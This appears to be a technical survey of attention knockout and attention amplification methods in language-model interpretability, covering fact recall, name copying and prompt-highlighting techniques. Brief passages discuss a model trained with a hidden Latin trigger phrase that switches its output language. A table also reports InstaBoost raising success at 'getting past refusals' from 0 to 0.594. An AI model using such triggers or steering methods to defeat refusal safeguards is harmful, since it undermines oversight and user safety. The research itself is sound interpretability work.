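If tokens are hidden only during generation, positions in the prompt can still attend to them. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make reasoning models answer at once by prefilling their thinking section with a statement that they had finished thinking. The models often reasoned anyway, especially on hard problems. QwQ-32B did so on 349 of 1,319 school-level problems and 28 of 30 competition problems. When it was about to reason, an average of 14.8% of the last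 prompt token's attention in layers 21 to 30 went to the question, compared with 11.9% otherwise. These figures exclude the first three tokens.

Zhu and colleagues then limited how much the models could attend to the question during generation. In some cases this stopped the models from writing out their reasoning, but it also made them less accurate on difficult problems. The models had already processed the question by then, and the tokens of the prefilled statement, which came after the question, could have absorbed some of its content. The experiment therefore measures how much the models gain from going back to the question while they write, rather than how much they need it overall.

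### How models copy a name from the prompt

A study by He and colleagues of name copying in Qwen3-8B-Base shows how much can depend on the reading position. They used 100 names of well-known people, 50 of them one token long and 50 two tokens long, in five prompt templates. The templates give the name as a friend's name, on a badge, in a visitors' book, as a stated fact, or in a list with "apple", "mouse" and "flute".

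They sorted the answers into five types: the exact name, another correct name for the same person, a wrong name, no name, and garbled text. One success rate counts only exact names, and a broader one also counts other correct names. They call all other tokens in the prompt context tokens.

In the first experiment, He and colleagues removed attention to the name in a window of eight layers, by zeroing it after the softmax, and moved this window through the model's 36 layers. This caused few or no failures in the first half of the model but many in the second, with peaks just past the middle and at the end. Between the peaks, near layer 24, four of the five templates were almost unaffected. The description of this experiment does not specify which positions lost access to the name.

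That test shows which layers the model cannot easily do without. To find out which layers are enough on their own, He and colleagues used a second prompt in which an unrelated token replaces the name, and ran the model three times.

1. They run the prompt containing the name, say "Einstein", up to the first layer of the window, and save the state at the name's position.
2. They run the prompt with the unrelated token and insert the saved state in that token's place at the start of the window. Within the window, the answer position can attend to it. At the end of the window they save the state of the answer position.
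3. They start the prompt with the unrelated token again, insert the saved answer state at the layer where the window ends, and let the model finish and write its answer.

In all three runs, context tokens cannot attend to the name's position, and the answer position can attend to it only within the window. If the model still answers "Einstein", the name must have reached the answer position directly, through attention within the window.

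He and colleagues tried windows of 8, 10 and 12 layers on the one-token names. Windows in the first half of the model never produced a correct name. In the second half, success peaked around layer 20 with the 8-layer window and rose steeply there with the other two. Near layer 24, success with the 8- and 10-layer windows dropped sharply, then partly recovered. The 12-layer window did best near the end of the model, where it no longer included layer 20 and came close to full recovery. They conclude that two separate groups of late layers are both necessary and sufficient for copying.

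Both words are a matter of degree here. The results show that each group can often supply a correct name without the other, but blocking either one makes the model copy less reliably, so neither is fully sufficient.

In a variation, He and colleagues let the layers outside a 10-layer window attend to the unrelated token that stood in for the name. Success generally rose, most of all for windows deep in the second half, even though the unrelated token should have added competing information. They infer that later layers can read the name from that position only if early layers attend to it. Another possible explanation is that attending to any token, even the wrong one, partly replaces the output a head loses through zeroing.

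In the second set of experiments, He and colleagues changed which positions could read the name. They hid it from the context tokens in every layer but let the answer position read everything. Although the answer position could read the name directly, the model gave a different name for the same person almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". It evidently retained the person's identity but partly lost which form of the name the prompt had used.

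The cut did more damage with the friend and list templates, where many answers were wrong. For example, the model answered "Mouse" when the list contained "Nobel". These were the only two templates in which the cut also weakened the answer position's own attention to the name. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its normal level in each head, almost all the answers again named the right person. So in these templates, the context tokens help the answer position attend to the name by attending to it themselves.

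Very little of this reading is necessary. For the same two templates, He and colleagues let the context tokens read the name in only two layers, either 5 and 6, 12 and 13, or 19 and 20. Each pair substantially increased the number of exact names, and the earliest pair helped most consistently. This also explains how layers in the first half can seem unimportant in the first experiment, since context tokens that lose access to the name in a window of eight layers can still read it in the others.

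It also limits what the three-run test can establish. The test always hides the name from the context tokens, so He and colleagues first removed the examples in which this alone led to a wrong name or garbled text. Four templates remained. They also used the general success rate, which accepts "George" for "Orwell". The test therefore shows that the late layers are sufficient to identify the person in prompts that do not depend on the context tokens, but not that they are sufficient to copy the exact name in any prompt.

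He and colleagues tested whether the context tokens store a copy of the name. They hid the name from the answer position, but the context tokens could still attend to it. Almost every answer was a wrong name or no name, so the context tokens did not hold a copy that the answer position could use.

They found what looks like an exception. Adding a short description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", substantially increased the number of correct answers, although most were still wrong. Descriptions that belonged to someone else did not help, and "a human" hardly helped. They conclude that a true description closely associated with the person can store the name. They argue that the model could not have guessed the name from "a physicist", because that also fits Newton.

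But guessing from the descriptions would produce the same pattern. A model given only "a physicist" is more likely to answer "Einstein" than one given no description, and more likely still than one given "a writer". "A human" barely narrows the possible answers. Keeping the descriptions but replacing each name with an unrelated token would show how many of the correct answers were guesses.

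## Choosing the layers

A knockout can give very different results depending on which layers it covers, even when the hidden tokens and reading position stay the same. Researchers mostly use four designs, compared here for a 32-layer model.

| Layers covered | Runs per prompt | Location of an effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 32 | A single layer | Other layers may make up for the loss |
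| Sliding window of nine | 24 | A run of nine layers | Blurred location |
| A few broad stages | 2 to 4 | A large part of the model | Results depend on the boundaries |
| All at once | 1 | None | No information about depth |

Hiding tokens at a single layer locates an effect most precisely, and it works well if each layer performs a different step. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model to find paths through trees. The prompt lists the tree's edges, then the goal and the starting point. From the second layer onward, each attention layer can move one edge back from the goal. Hiding tokens at three of these layers at once would merge three steps into one effect.

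Large language models tend to spread a transfer of information over several layers. When Geva and colleagues hid the relation words at one layer of GPT-2, the answer's probability hardly changed, but hiding them over several layers clearly lowered it. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in Gaperon-8B, a model trained to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. They corrupted the phrase, then restored the output of one attention head at a time in layers 3 to 6. No head brought back more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for only 20 to 25%.

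Suppressing attention across a sliding window of layers can reveal transfers of information that single-layer tests miss. Suppose layers 12 and 14 can each supply the last position with the information that a question is about Japan. Hiding "Japan" at only one of these layers leaves the answer unchanged, but hiding it at both changes the answer. A window's effect can therefore be larger than the sum of its single-layer effects. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured this difference for a related method, which restores feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL after corrupting the prompt. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from summing the single-layer effects.

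Using a window of layers can make a weak peak look like a strong one. *Towards Best Practices* therefore recommends trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. For suppression I would run both, since a single-layer sweep takes about as much compute as a window sweep.

Testing broad stages takes few runs and gives results that are easy to report, but the researcher has to choose the boundaries, often before knowing where the transfer happens. A single "late" stage would have merged the two groups of late layers that He and colleagues found in name copying. A later section describes the four stages that Wu and colleagues propose for LLaMA 2.

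Hiding tokens in all layers is a sensible first run because it measures how much the reading position depends on attending to them directly at any depth. If the model still gives the same answer, sweeping through the layers is unlikely to reveal much, though the model may still be getting the information through other tokens.

### Leakage: why hiding tokens may change nothing

If hiding tokens in a few layers has no effect, the model may still have used them. The last position may have attended to them before or after the blocked layers, or received their content through other tokens.

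In Gaperon-8B, information about the Latin phrase reaches the last position early, in layers 3 to 7, and stays in that position's residual stream until the final layer. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the switch to French by corrupting this one position at any layer. A knockout that blocked attention to the phrase only in later layers could easily miss its influence.

In the path-finding model, information about one token reaches later layers through another token. Each edge in the prompt is a pair of tokens, a source A followed by a target B. The first attention layer copies A's content into the stream at B. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the whole edge from B's stream alone, and its F1 score rose from 0.11 before this layer to 1.00 after it. Later layers find the edge by attending to B and take A's identity from there. Hiding A from the last position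 in layers 2 to 6 should therefore do little, even though the model cannot find the path without A. Hiding A from B in the first layer would test whether the model depends on the copy made there.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for leakage, and they block several layers at once partly to reduce it. As with Mamba, a large drop is stronger evidence than a null result.

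A null result is more informative when every later position is blocked from attending to the chosen tokens, from a selected layer through the last. If the output does not change, any information it depends on from those tokens had already moved to later positions before the selected layer.

*Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, 2024) used this design to study translation between English and French. The prompt contained example translations, with or without an instruction, followed by a new sentence. The researchers masked attention to the examples from a given layer onward and moved that starting layer up through the model. When the mask started early, the models hardly translated. As the starting layer moved through the middle layers, translation quality rose steeply, in places by more than 20 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap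 with a reference translation. Quality then levelled off well before the last layer, which suggests that the new sentence's positions already encoded the task.

The plateau was specific to the examples. To check whether the models still needed any of the prompt by then, Sia and colleagues hid all of it from a given layer onward, including the sentence to translate, and left only the generated text visible. The models needed access to the prompt until much later layers, and GPT-Neo and LLaMA never recovered their normal performance under this mask.

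The same design can show when attention weights are misleading. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais et al., 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes video, sound and text. In the 3B version, the last position's attention to video jumps at layer 31 and stays high. Yet hiding the video from that position in the last five layers left accuracy unchanged at 42.24%, and hiding both video and sound from all the text gave 42.52%.

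### How GPT-2 and GPT-J recall a fact

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in the form researchers now commonly use. They took facts from CounterFact, a dataset of statements such as "Beats Music is owned by Apple", removed the answers, and kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly. This left 1,209 prompts for the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

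In separate runs, one study blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens, to all the other earlier tokens, or to itself. It did this in a window around each layer in turn, nine layers wide in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and recorded the relative change in the answer's probability.

Suppressing attention to the subject in the middle-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Suppressing attention to the other tokens, which include the relation words, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation thus seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

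Word order could have produced this pattern, so Geva and colleagues compared prompts that begin with the subject to prompts where it comes later. The subject mattered at the same depth in both. When the relation words came first, however, hiding them did more damage over a wider range of layers. Some of this was due to the special role of the first token. In GPT-J, hiding the non-subject tokens in layers 5 to 20 reduced the probability by about 20% if the first token was among them, and by less than 5% if it stayed visible. The two separate peaks remained in both cases.

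These results show when the last position depends on the subject, but not whether it receives the subject's identity, a collection of facts about the subject, or the answer itself. Geva and colleagues needed several more experiments to decide between these possibilities.

They first examined the residual stream at the subject's last token. At each layer they used it to rank the vocabulary, as the model does with its final state, and took the top 50 tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the list for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "suit" and "armor". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The initial vectors of the subject's tokens scored much lower, averaging 19.3% in GPT-2 even for the best token in each subject.

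To find where these associations came from, they set the outputs of ten consecutive feed-forward or attention sublayers to zero at that position. Removing early feed-forward outputs reduced the share of related words at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. They concluded that the early feed-forward layers build up associations with the subject.

Next they tested whether attention brings the answer to the last position. They converted each attention layer's output at that position into a vocabulary ranking and checked whether the model's eventual answer ranked first. It did in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. The attention layers that ranked the answer first coincided with those where hiding the subject hurt the prediction most. When they hid the subject from the last position, the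 rate for attention fell to 30.2%.

The answer's average rank at the subject's position was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000, so the attention layers had to select it from many candidates rather than copy an already prominent answer. They also depended on associations that had built up earlier. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers an early version of the subject's state, the answer ranked first up to 50% less often.

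Finally, they looked for the facts in the attention heads' parameters. Among the cases where attention produced the answer, 30.2% in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J had a head whose weights map one of the subject's tokens to the answer, with the answer among the ten strongest matches. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

Geva and colleagues combine these findings into a three-step account, in which early feed-forward layers add associations to the subject's last token, information about the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads then use that information to extract the right answer from the subject. The timing of these steps has the best support, because it comes from direct interventions and a gradient-based analysis agrees with it. In that analysis, the subject's position stayed relevant until about two thirds of the way through the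 model, and the relation words only for the first few layers. Endy and colleagues later found the same dependence on the subject in the late-middle layers of three versions of Llama 3, two of Mistral, and Mamba.

The roles of the components are less certain. Geva and colleagues note that converting an intermediate state into a vocabulary ranking only approximates what the state contains, especially in early layers. Words from Wikipedia paragraphs about a subject are not necessarily facts about it. For almost a third of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer did not rank first at any attention layer.

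### Label words in early and late layers

Wang and colleagues compared the first five layers with the last five instead of sliding a window across the layers. Stopping the answer labels in few-shot prompts from attending to earlier text mattered only in the first five. They used 1,000 test inputs from each of four classification datasets (film reviews, question types, news topics and emotions), with one solved example per class. Their comparison with random non-label words suggests that the damage did not come simply from disrupting early attention.

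The null result for the last five layers is weaker evidence than it appears. In the final layer, information gathered at a label position cannot affect the answer, because no later attention layer can carry it to the last position. The layers just before it leave few opportunities for this transfer. Some of the contrast between early and late layers would therefore appear in any model, regardless of the role its labels play. The negligible effect of isolating the labels in a larger number of late layers is more informative.

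Wang and colleagues obtained the same contrast in LLaMA-33B with the meaningless labels "A" and "B". With eight examples per class, the model classified 83.0% of film reviews correctly. Labels therefore do not need their ordinary meaning to collect information.

The other half of their account is that the last position reads the labels in deep layers (roughly the second half of the model). They tested this by measuring how well its attention to each label predicted the model's answer, not by hiding the labels from it. The score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, approached 0.8 in deep layers. This is a correlation, so the attention could follow the model's preference for a label rather than cause it.

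A separate experiment gives better support. GPT-J received only the saved states of the labels and of formatting words such as "Review:" in place of the examples. It chose the same label as with the full examples 89% of the time. When the states of random words replaced those of the labels, agreement was 49%, or 71% for the best of 20 random selections. So the label states contain much of what the model needs from the examples, but this test does not show at which layers the last position reads them.

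### A different division of labour in Qwen

Geva and colleagues studied only two models from the GPT family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were versions of Qwen and LLaMA trained further on the outputs of a larger model. For each model, they used 100 facts that the model could complete correctly and focused on the subject's last token.

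Their experiments remove or restore a layer's whole attention or feed-forward output at that token, rather than hiding particular tokens from it. In one experiment, they corrupted the subject with noise and restored one output at a time. Restoring early feed-forward outputs did the most to recover the answer in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention outputs had a notably large effect.

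In another experiment, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens were related to the subject, including words with similar meanings as well as exact matches. Removing early attention substantially lowered the count in the Qwen-based models, while the GPT and LLaMA models depended mainly on early feed-forward layers. They conclude that Qwen models rely more on early attention to recall facts.

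One of their own tests suggests the opposite. They restored the subject's state but kept one component at its corrupted value, choosing the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restoration effect was lost.

| Model | Attention kept corrupted | Feed-forward kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
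| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, attention matters less in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues attribute the result to leakage, in which information gets around a blocked attention layer. They consider setting the outputs to zero more reliable.

Setting attention outputs to zero has the same problem as zeroing attention weights, since later layers may depend on some output being there, whatever it contains. A corrupted output still has a fairly normal size. Replacing the attention outputs with their average over many prompts would help separate the two explanations.

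Multi-token names, whose tokens attention has to combine, do not seem to explain the restoration result. Choe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 single-token subjects, and early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT models. This leaves open which tokens the subject's token gets information from. Hiding earlier tokens from it one class at a time, in the early layers only, would be a good way to find out.

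Model family does not fully predict the results either. Removing early attention caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B, as it did in Qwen, but the 7B DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared the size of the feed-forward layers, the number and type of attention heads, the tokenizer and the vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences. For now, researchers cannot assume that layers chosen on GPT-2 will be right for Qwen.

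### Window size and models of different depth

Suppressing attention over a window of layers makes a transfer look more spread out than it is. Suppose information moves from "Japan" to the last position only at layer 20. Suppressing that attention in any nine-layer window that includes layer 20 then lowers the answer's probability, so a plot against the window's centre shows a drop across layers 16 to 24. In general, if the transfer spans m consecutive layers, a window of k layers can produce a drop up to m + k − 1 layers wide.

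The edges of the drop can help narrow down which layers matter. In the example, the first window with an effect covers layers 12 to 20 and the last covers layers 20 to 28. They share only layer 20. This works less well when several layers can replace one another, because the drop then appears only when the window covers enough of them.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues tried windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers on questions about who is speaking in a video. Windows of 1 and 3 layers gave shallow, noisy drops in probability. With 11 layers, the drop from hiding the question was so wide that they could no longer see where the transfer ended. Windows of 7 and 9 layers both gave clear results, and the researchers chose 7 because it better preserved the point where the probability recovers.

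Geva and colleagues varied the window width from 1 to 21 layers. They found the same two peaks at every width, except in the single-layer result for relation words in GPT-2, and wider windows produced larger drops. A peak's location is more convincing when it appears at several widths, but the size of the drop means little unless the study also reports the width.

The same number of layers can also be a very different share of the model.

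| Model | Layers | Window | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Geva and colleagues) | 48 | 9 | 19% |
| GPT-J (Geva and colleagues) | 28 | 5 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B (Suharitdamrong and colleagues) | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B (Suharitdamrong and colleagues) | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| Mamba-1 130M (Endy and colleagues) | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |

Endy and colleagues found that suppressing attention across nine-layer windows impaired their smallest models much more than the larger ones. With narrower windows, the small models behaved more like the large ones, so the window size accounted for much of the difference. When comparing models, it is therefore better to keep the share of layers in the window roughly constant, as Geva and colleagues did, than to use the same number of layers for each model.

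Location needs a common scale too. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which restores internal states in windows of two or four layers, gives a formula for a window's relative depth:

relative depth = [s + (w − 1)/2] / (L − 1)

Here s is the window's first layer, counting from zero, while w is the window's width and L is the number of layers in the model. The result runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. A nine-layer window that starts at layer 20 of GPT-2 has a relative depth of 24/47, or 0.51. A five-layer window that starts at layer 12 of GPT-J has a relative depth of 14/27, or 0.52, so the two windows are comparable.

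Not all published plots follow this convention. Geva and colleagues plot the layer at the centre of the window, while Endy and colleagues plot the relative depth of its first layer. A nine-layer window therefore appears four layers earlier in the second kind of plot, a sixth of the depth of a 24-layer model. Some studies also let the window extend past the last layer. When Choe and colleagues removed outputs from five layers at a time, the window that started at the last layer contained only that layer, so a weak effect there may reflect a smaller intervention.

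Even on a common scale, layers at the same depth can do different things in different models. Sia and colleagues studied three base models with nearly the same number of layers. LLaMA-7B stopped depending on the translation examples at around layer 14 of 32 when translating into English and layer 18 when translating into French. For BLOOM-3B this happened at layers 15 to 20 of 30, and for GPT-Neo only at about layer 25 of 32. Applying LLaMA-7B's boundary to GPT-Neo would have blocked attention to the examples while the model was still using them.

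## Comparing suppression with amplification

Most of the experiments so far hide tokens completely. A researcher can also adjust attention to a token class by adding a finite number b to the class's attention logits. A negative b suppresses the class and a positive b amplifies it. Setting b to minus infinity hides the class completely, which is attention knockout.

### One formula for both directions

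Suppose a head gives a token class a total weight w. Adding b to the logits multiplies the exponentials of these tokens by e^b and leaves all the others as they were, so after the softmax the class has the weight

new w = w · e^b / (1 − w + w · e^b)

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with a multiplier λ in place of e^b to make chat models less likely to adopt a user's mistakes. The formula preserves the relative weights among tokens inside the class and among those outside it.

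The formula is easier to apply to odds, w/(1 − w), because adding b multiplies the odds by e^b. A b of 2.30 multiplies them by 10, and a b of −2.30 divides them by 10. A class with a weight of 0.10 has odds of 1 to 9. The positive b changes these to 10 to 9, a weight of 0.53, and the negative b changes them to 1 to 90, a weight of 0.011.

| Starting weight | After tenfold amplification | Change | After tenfold suppression | Change |
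|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.092 | +0.082 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | +0.43 | 0.011 | −0.089 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | +0.41 | 0.091 | −0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | +0.18 | 0.29 | −0.51 |

Adding an amount to the logits of a token class can shift much more or much less attention than subtracting the same amount. Amplification shifts more if the class starts with less than half of the head's attention, and suppression shifts more if it starts with over half.

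The head's output changes in proportion to the weight that moves. If v is now the average value of the tokens in the class and r that of the remaining tokens, then

change in output = (new w − w)(v − r)

Setting the new weight to zero gives the earlier result for masking, w(r − v). In the invented head from that calculation, "Japan" has a weight of 0.15, the opening marker has a weight of 0.70, and the output is 1.40. Amplifying "Japan" tenfold raises the output by 2.64, while suppressing it tenfold lowers the output by 0.72. For the marker, suppression has the larger effect, raising the output by 2.38, while amplification lowers it by 1.21.

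Removing a token class completely shifts only the attention weight that the class had. If that weight is 0.10, multiplying the class's odds by 2.25 adds as much weight as removal takes away, and for classes with very little weight a factor of about 2 is enough. When a class receives little attention, amplifying its odds tenfold is therefore a much larger intervention than removing it.

*CounterCount* (2026) alters the attention of vision-language models while they count parts of objects in pictures. It treats amplification, suppression and masking as the same operation with different multipliers, and notes that a multiplier applied to every token cancels out in the softmax. Amplifying one class of tokens tenfold therefore gives exactly the same weights as suppressing all the other tokens tenfold, so "amplification" and "suppression" have a definite meaning only when the researcher specifies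 the class.

### AtMan and the problem with multiplying logits

*ATMAN* (2023), an early method for both suppression and amplification, multiplies attention logits instead of adding to them. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues designed it to find which parts of a prompt a prediction depends on without the large amount of memory needed to compute gradients. They multiply a token's attention logits by 1 − f in every head of every layer, and call this suppression when f is between 0 and 1 and amplification when f is negative. For their explanations they fixed f at 0.9, which shrinks each logit to a tenth of its size.

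AtMan suppresses one token at a time and records how much the loss on the model's expected continuation rises. The loss is the negative logarithm of the continuation's probability. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the continuation "fries" has a loss of 1.72. Suppressing "burgers" raises the loss to 14.2, more than suppressing any other word does, and so lowers the probability of "fries" from about 18% to less than one in a million. In another prompt, which mentions both soccer and math, amplifying or suppressing either word moves the model's continuation towards or away from that topic.

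Suppressing single tokens works less well for pictures, because an object usually covers many patches and the model can identify it from any of them. Deiseroth and colleagues therefore suppress a patch together with all patches that have closely similar embeddings. On a set of labelled photographs, the resulting maps matched the outlines of the named objects with a mean average precision of 65.5, against 60.5 for the best gradient-based method. On a reading comprehension dataset the margin was smaller, 73.7 against 72.7. They also report that scaling attention down mildly gave better explanations than masking the tokens completely.

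However, this multiplication is a flawed way to suppress attention because it moves logits towards zero, which lowers positive logits, raises negative ones and leaves zero logits unchanged. With f at 0.9, a logit of 3 becomes 0.3 and its exponential falls by a factor of 15, while a logit of −3 becomes −0.3 and its exponential rises by the same factor.

The sign of a logit has no meaning of its own, either. Adding 5 to every logit in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, but it would change AtMan's effect on them. In the formula above, AtMan sets b to −f times the logit, so b varies in size, and possibly in sign, across heads and reading positions. The result for "burgers" still shows that the prediction is very sensitive to attention to that word, but not that every head attended to it less. Adding the same negative b for every head and reading position avoids this problem.

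### Four methods that amplify part of a prompt

Several later methods make models more useful by amplifying attention, usually to an instruction or an important fact in the prompt. Their developers measured the effects of amplification on many models, though they were not trying to find out which layers use which tokens. Each method can be written as a change to the logits.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which multiplies the weights of all tokens outside the chosen passage by 0.01 and renormalises. This is equivalent to amplifying the passage a hundredfold, or adding 4.6 to its logits. In a head where the passage has a weight of 0.10, this raises it to 0.92.

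PASTA makes this change only in some heads. To select them, Zhang and colleagues amplified the passage in one head at a time on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks, ranked the heads by the resulting performance, and kept those that ranked highly on every task. They recommend using 50 to 150 heads. The average score over the four tasks rose from 67.3 to 95.5 for LLaMA-7B and from 45.0 to 85.2 for GPT-J. When they left the evaluated task out of the head selection, the averages were 85.9 and 77.8.

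In one task, the prompt states an old fact and then a new one that replaces it, and PASTA amplifies the new one. LLaMA-7B gave the new fact the higher probability in 58.5% of cases without PASTA and 99.6% with it. Another task provides a person's biography and asks for their occupation in JSON, and PASTA amplifies this instruction. GPT-J's share of valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, but it made less use of the biography, and its share of answers with the correct occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Applying PASTA to a different set of heads, selected for this task alone, raised both shares.

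SpotLight, by Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, works in every head of every layer, but only where the passage receives less than a target share t of the attention. There it adds log(t/w) to the logits. Putting this into the formula gives

new w = t / (1 − w + t)

which always lies between t/(1 + t) and t. With their usual target of 0.1, a head that had neglected the passage ends up giving it between 0.091 and 0.1, and a head that already exceeded the target stays as it was.

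Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction rose from 0.42 to 0.51, compared with 0.44 under PASTA. They also amplified attention to the relevant facts in questions that require information from several paragraphs, and the same model's share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.54 to 0.59.

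InstaBoost has the simplest rule. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add the same constant b to the instruction's logits in all heads and layers. They choose the multiplier e^b between 1 and 20 for each task, using separate validation examples, and reject values that make the output too garbled. The table gives success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on their 15 tasks, grouped by type.

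| Type of task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persona | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Expressing an emotion | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| Getting past refusals | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |
| Question answering | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |

InstaBoost and SpotLight differ most in heads that ordinarily give the instruction almost no attention. If such a head gives it a weight of 0.0001, SpotLight with a target of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1,000 and raises the weight to 0.091, while InstaBoost with a multiplier of 10 raises it only to 0.001. InstaBoost therefore mostly strengthens attention that the instruction already receives, whereas SpotLight also makes heads attend to the instruction when they would otherwise attend almost entirely to other tokens.

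These three methods change the logits or weights directly, so they cannot use the fastest attention kernels in their standard form. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEKA, which changes the key vectors instead. In simplified form, it replaces the key k of each highlighted token with k + gPk, where P picks out certain directions of the key and g sets the strength. To find the directions, Li and colleagues compared a model's keys for the same text after a relevant question and after an irrelevant one. SEKA edits the keys only in heads where this difference is large, mostly in the middle and late layers.

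In the test with an old and a new fact, SEKA raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 39.0% to 99.1%, while PASTA raised it to 92.7%. SEKA added 0.03 seconds per prompt, and PASTA added 1.03 seconds. Li and colleagues also gave models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually do worst when the answer is in the middle, but highlighting roughly passages 5 to 25 made them do best there. Highlighting all 30 passages helped mainly when the answer was near the beginning or end. When it was in the middle, the gains were smaller, and models sometimes found it less often than without highlighting.

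SEKA is less suitable as a probe because the change it makes to a logit, g · q · Pk / √d, depends on the query q as well as the key k. If the query points away from the selected part of the key, Pk, the change is negative and attention to the highlighted token falls. As with AtMan, researchers interpreting the result should measure the attention weights before and after the intervention rather than infer its effect from its name.

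| Method | Added to the logits of the chosen tokens | Heads and layers |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | −f times the logit | All |
| PASTA | log 100 = 4.6 | Selected heads |
| SpotLight | log(t/w) if w is below t, otherwise nothing | All |
| InstaBoost | A constant, at most log 20 = 3.0 | All |
| SEKA | g · q · Pk / √d | Selected heads, mostly in middle and late layers |

### Is amplification less stable than suppression?

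In *LayerCake*, Wu and colleagues say they chose suppression because it "avoids the instability often introduced by attention amplification". They don't define instability or report an amplification experiment. They could mean that amplification disturbs the attention layers more, or that it more often makes the model produce bad text.

On the first reading, the arithmetic supports the claim for some of their token classes and contradicts it for others. Function words received little attention at every depth in LLaMA 2, so removing them moves little weight, and amplifying them by more than a factor of about 2 would move more. Punctuation, which in their scheme includes the opening marker, received the most attention in layers 0 to 4. If punctuation holds a share w of the weight in a head, amplifying it can add at most 1 − w, so removing it moves more weight than any amplification could when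 w is more than half. For punctuation in the early layers, complete suppression may well be more disruptive.

On the second reading, there is good evidence that strong amplification can damage a model's output. Venkateswaran and Contractor got incoherent text from SpotLight with an extreme target. Guardieiro and colleagues instructed a model to sound sad and asked it "How do you define art?" With a SpotLight target of 0.2, the model gave a sad answer to the question, but at 0.4 it expressed deep sadness and said nothing about art. By the formula above, a target of 0.4 makes every head give the instruction at least 0.29 of its attention, which leaves much less for the question.

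In the same test, however, amplifying attention with InstaBoost still gave a relevant answer at a multiplier of 19, although the text was somewhat less fluent than at a multiplier of 3. Guardieiro and colleagues plotted fluency and relevance over a range of strengths for two tasks. Both declined only slightly under InstaBoost, while relevance fell steeply under SpotLight.

Changing attention in every head can help or hurt performance, probably depending on how strong the change is. When Zhang and colleagues applied PASTA to all the heads of LLaMA-7B, it did worse on the JSON task than no intervention. SpotLight and InstaBoost also change every head, but they usually improve performance, and their changes can be much weaker. A head that gives an instruction a weight of 0.10 gives it 0.92 under PASTA, 0.53 under InstaBoost with a multiplier of 10, and still 0.10 under SpotLight with its usual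 target. However, when PASTA was applied only to selected heads, its performance depended little on the exact scaling factor, as long as it did not remove the other tokens completely, and this does not fit the explanation well.

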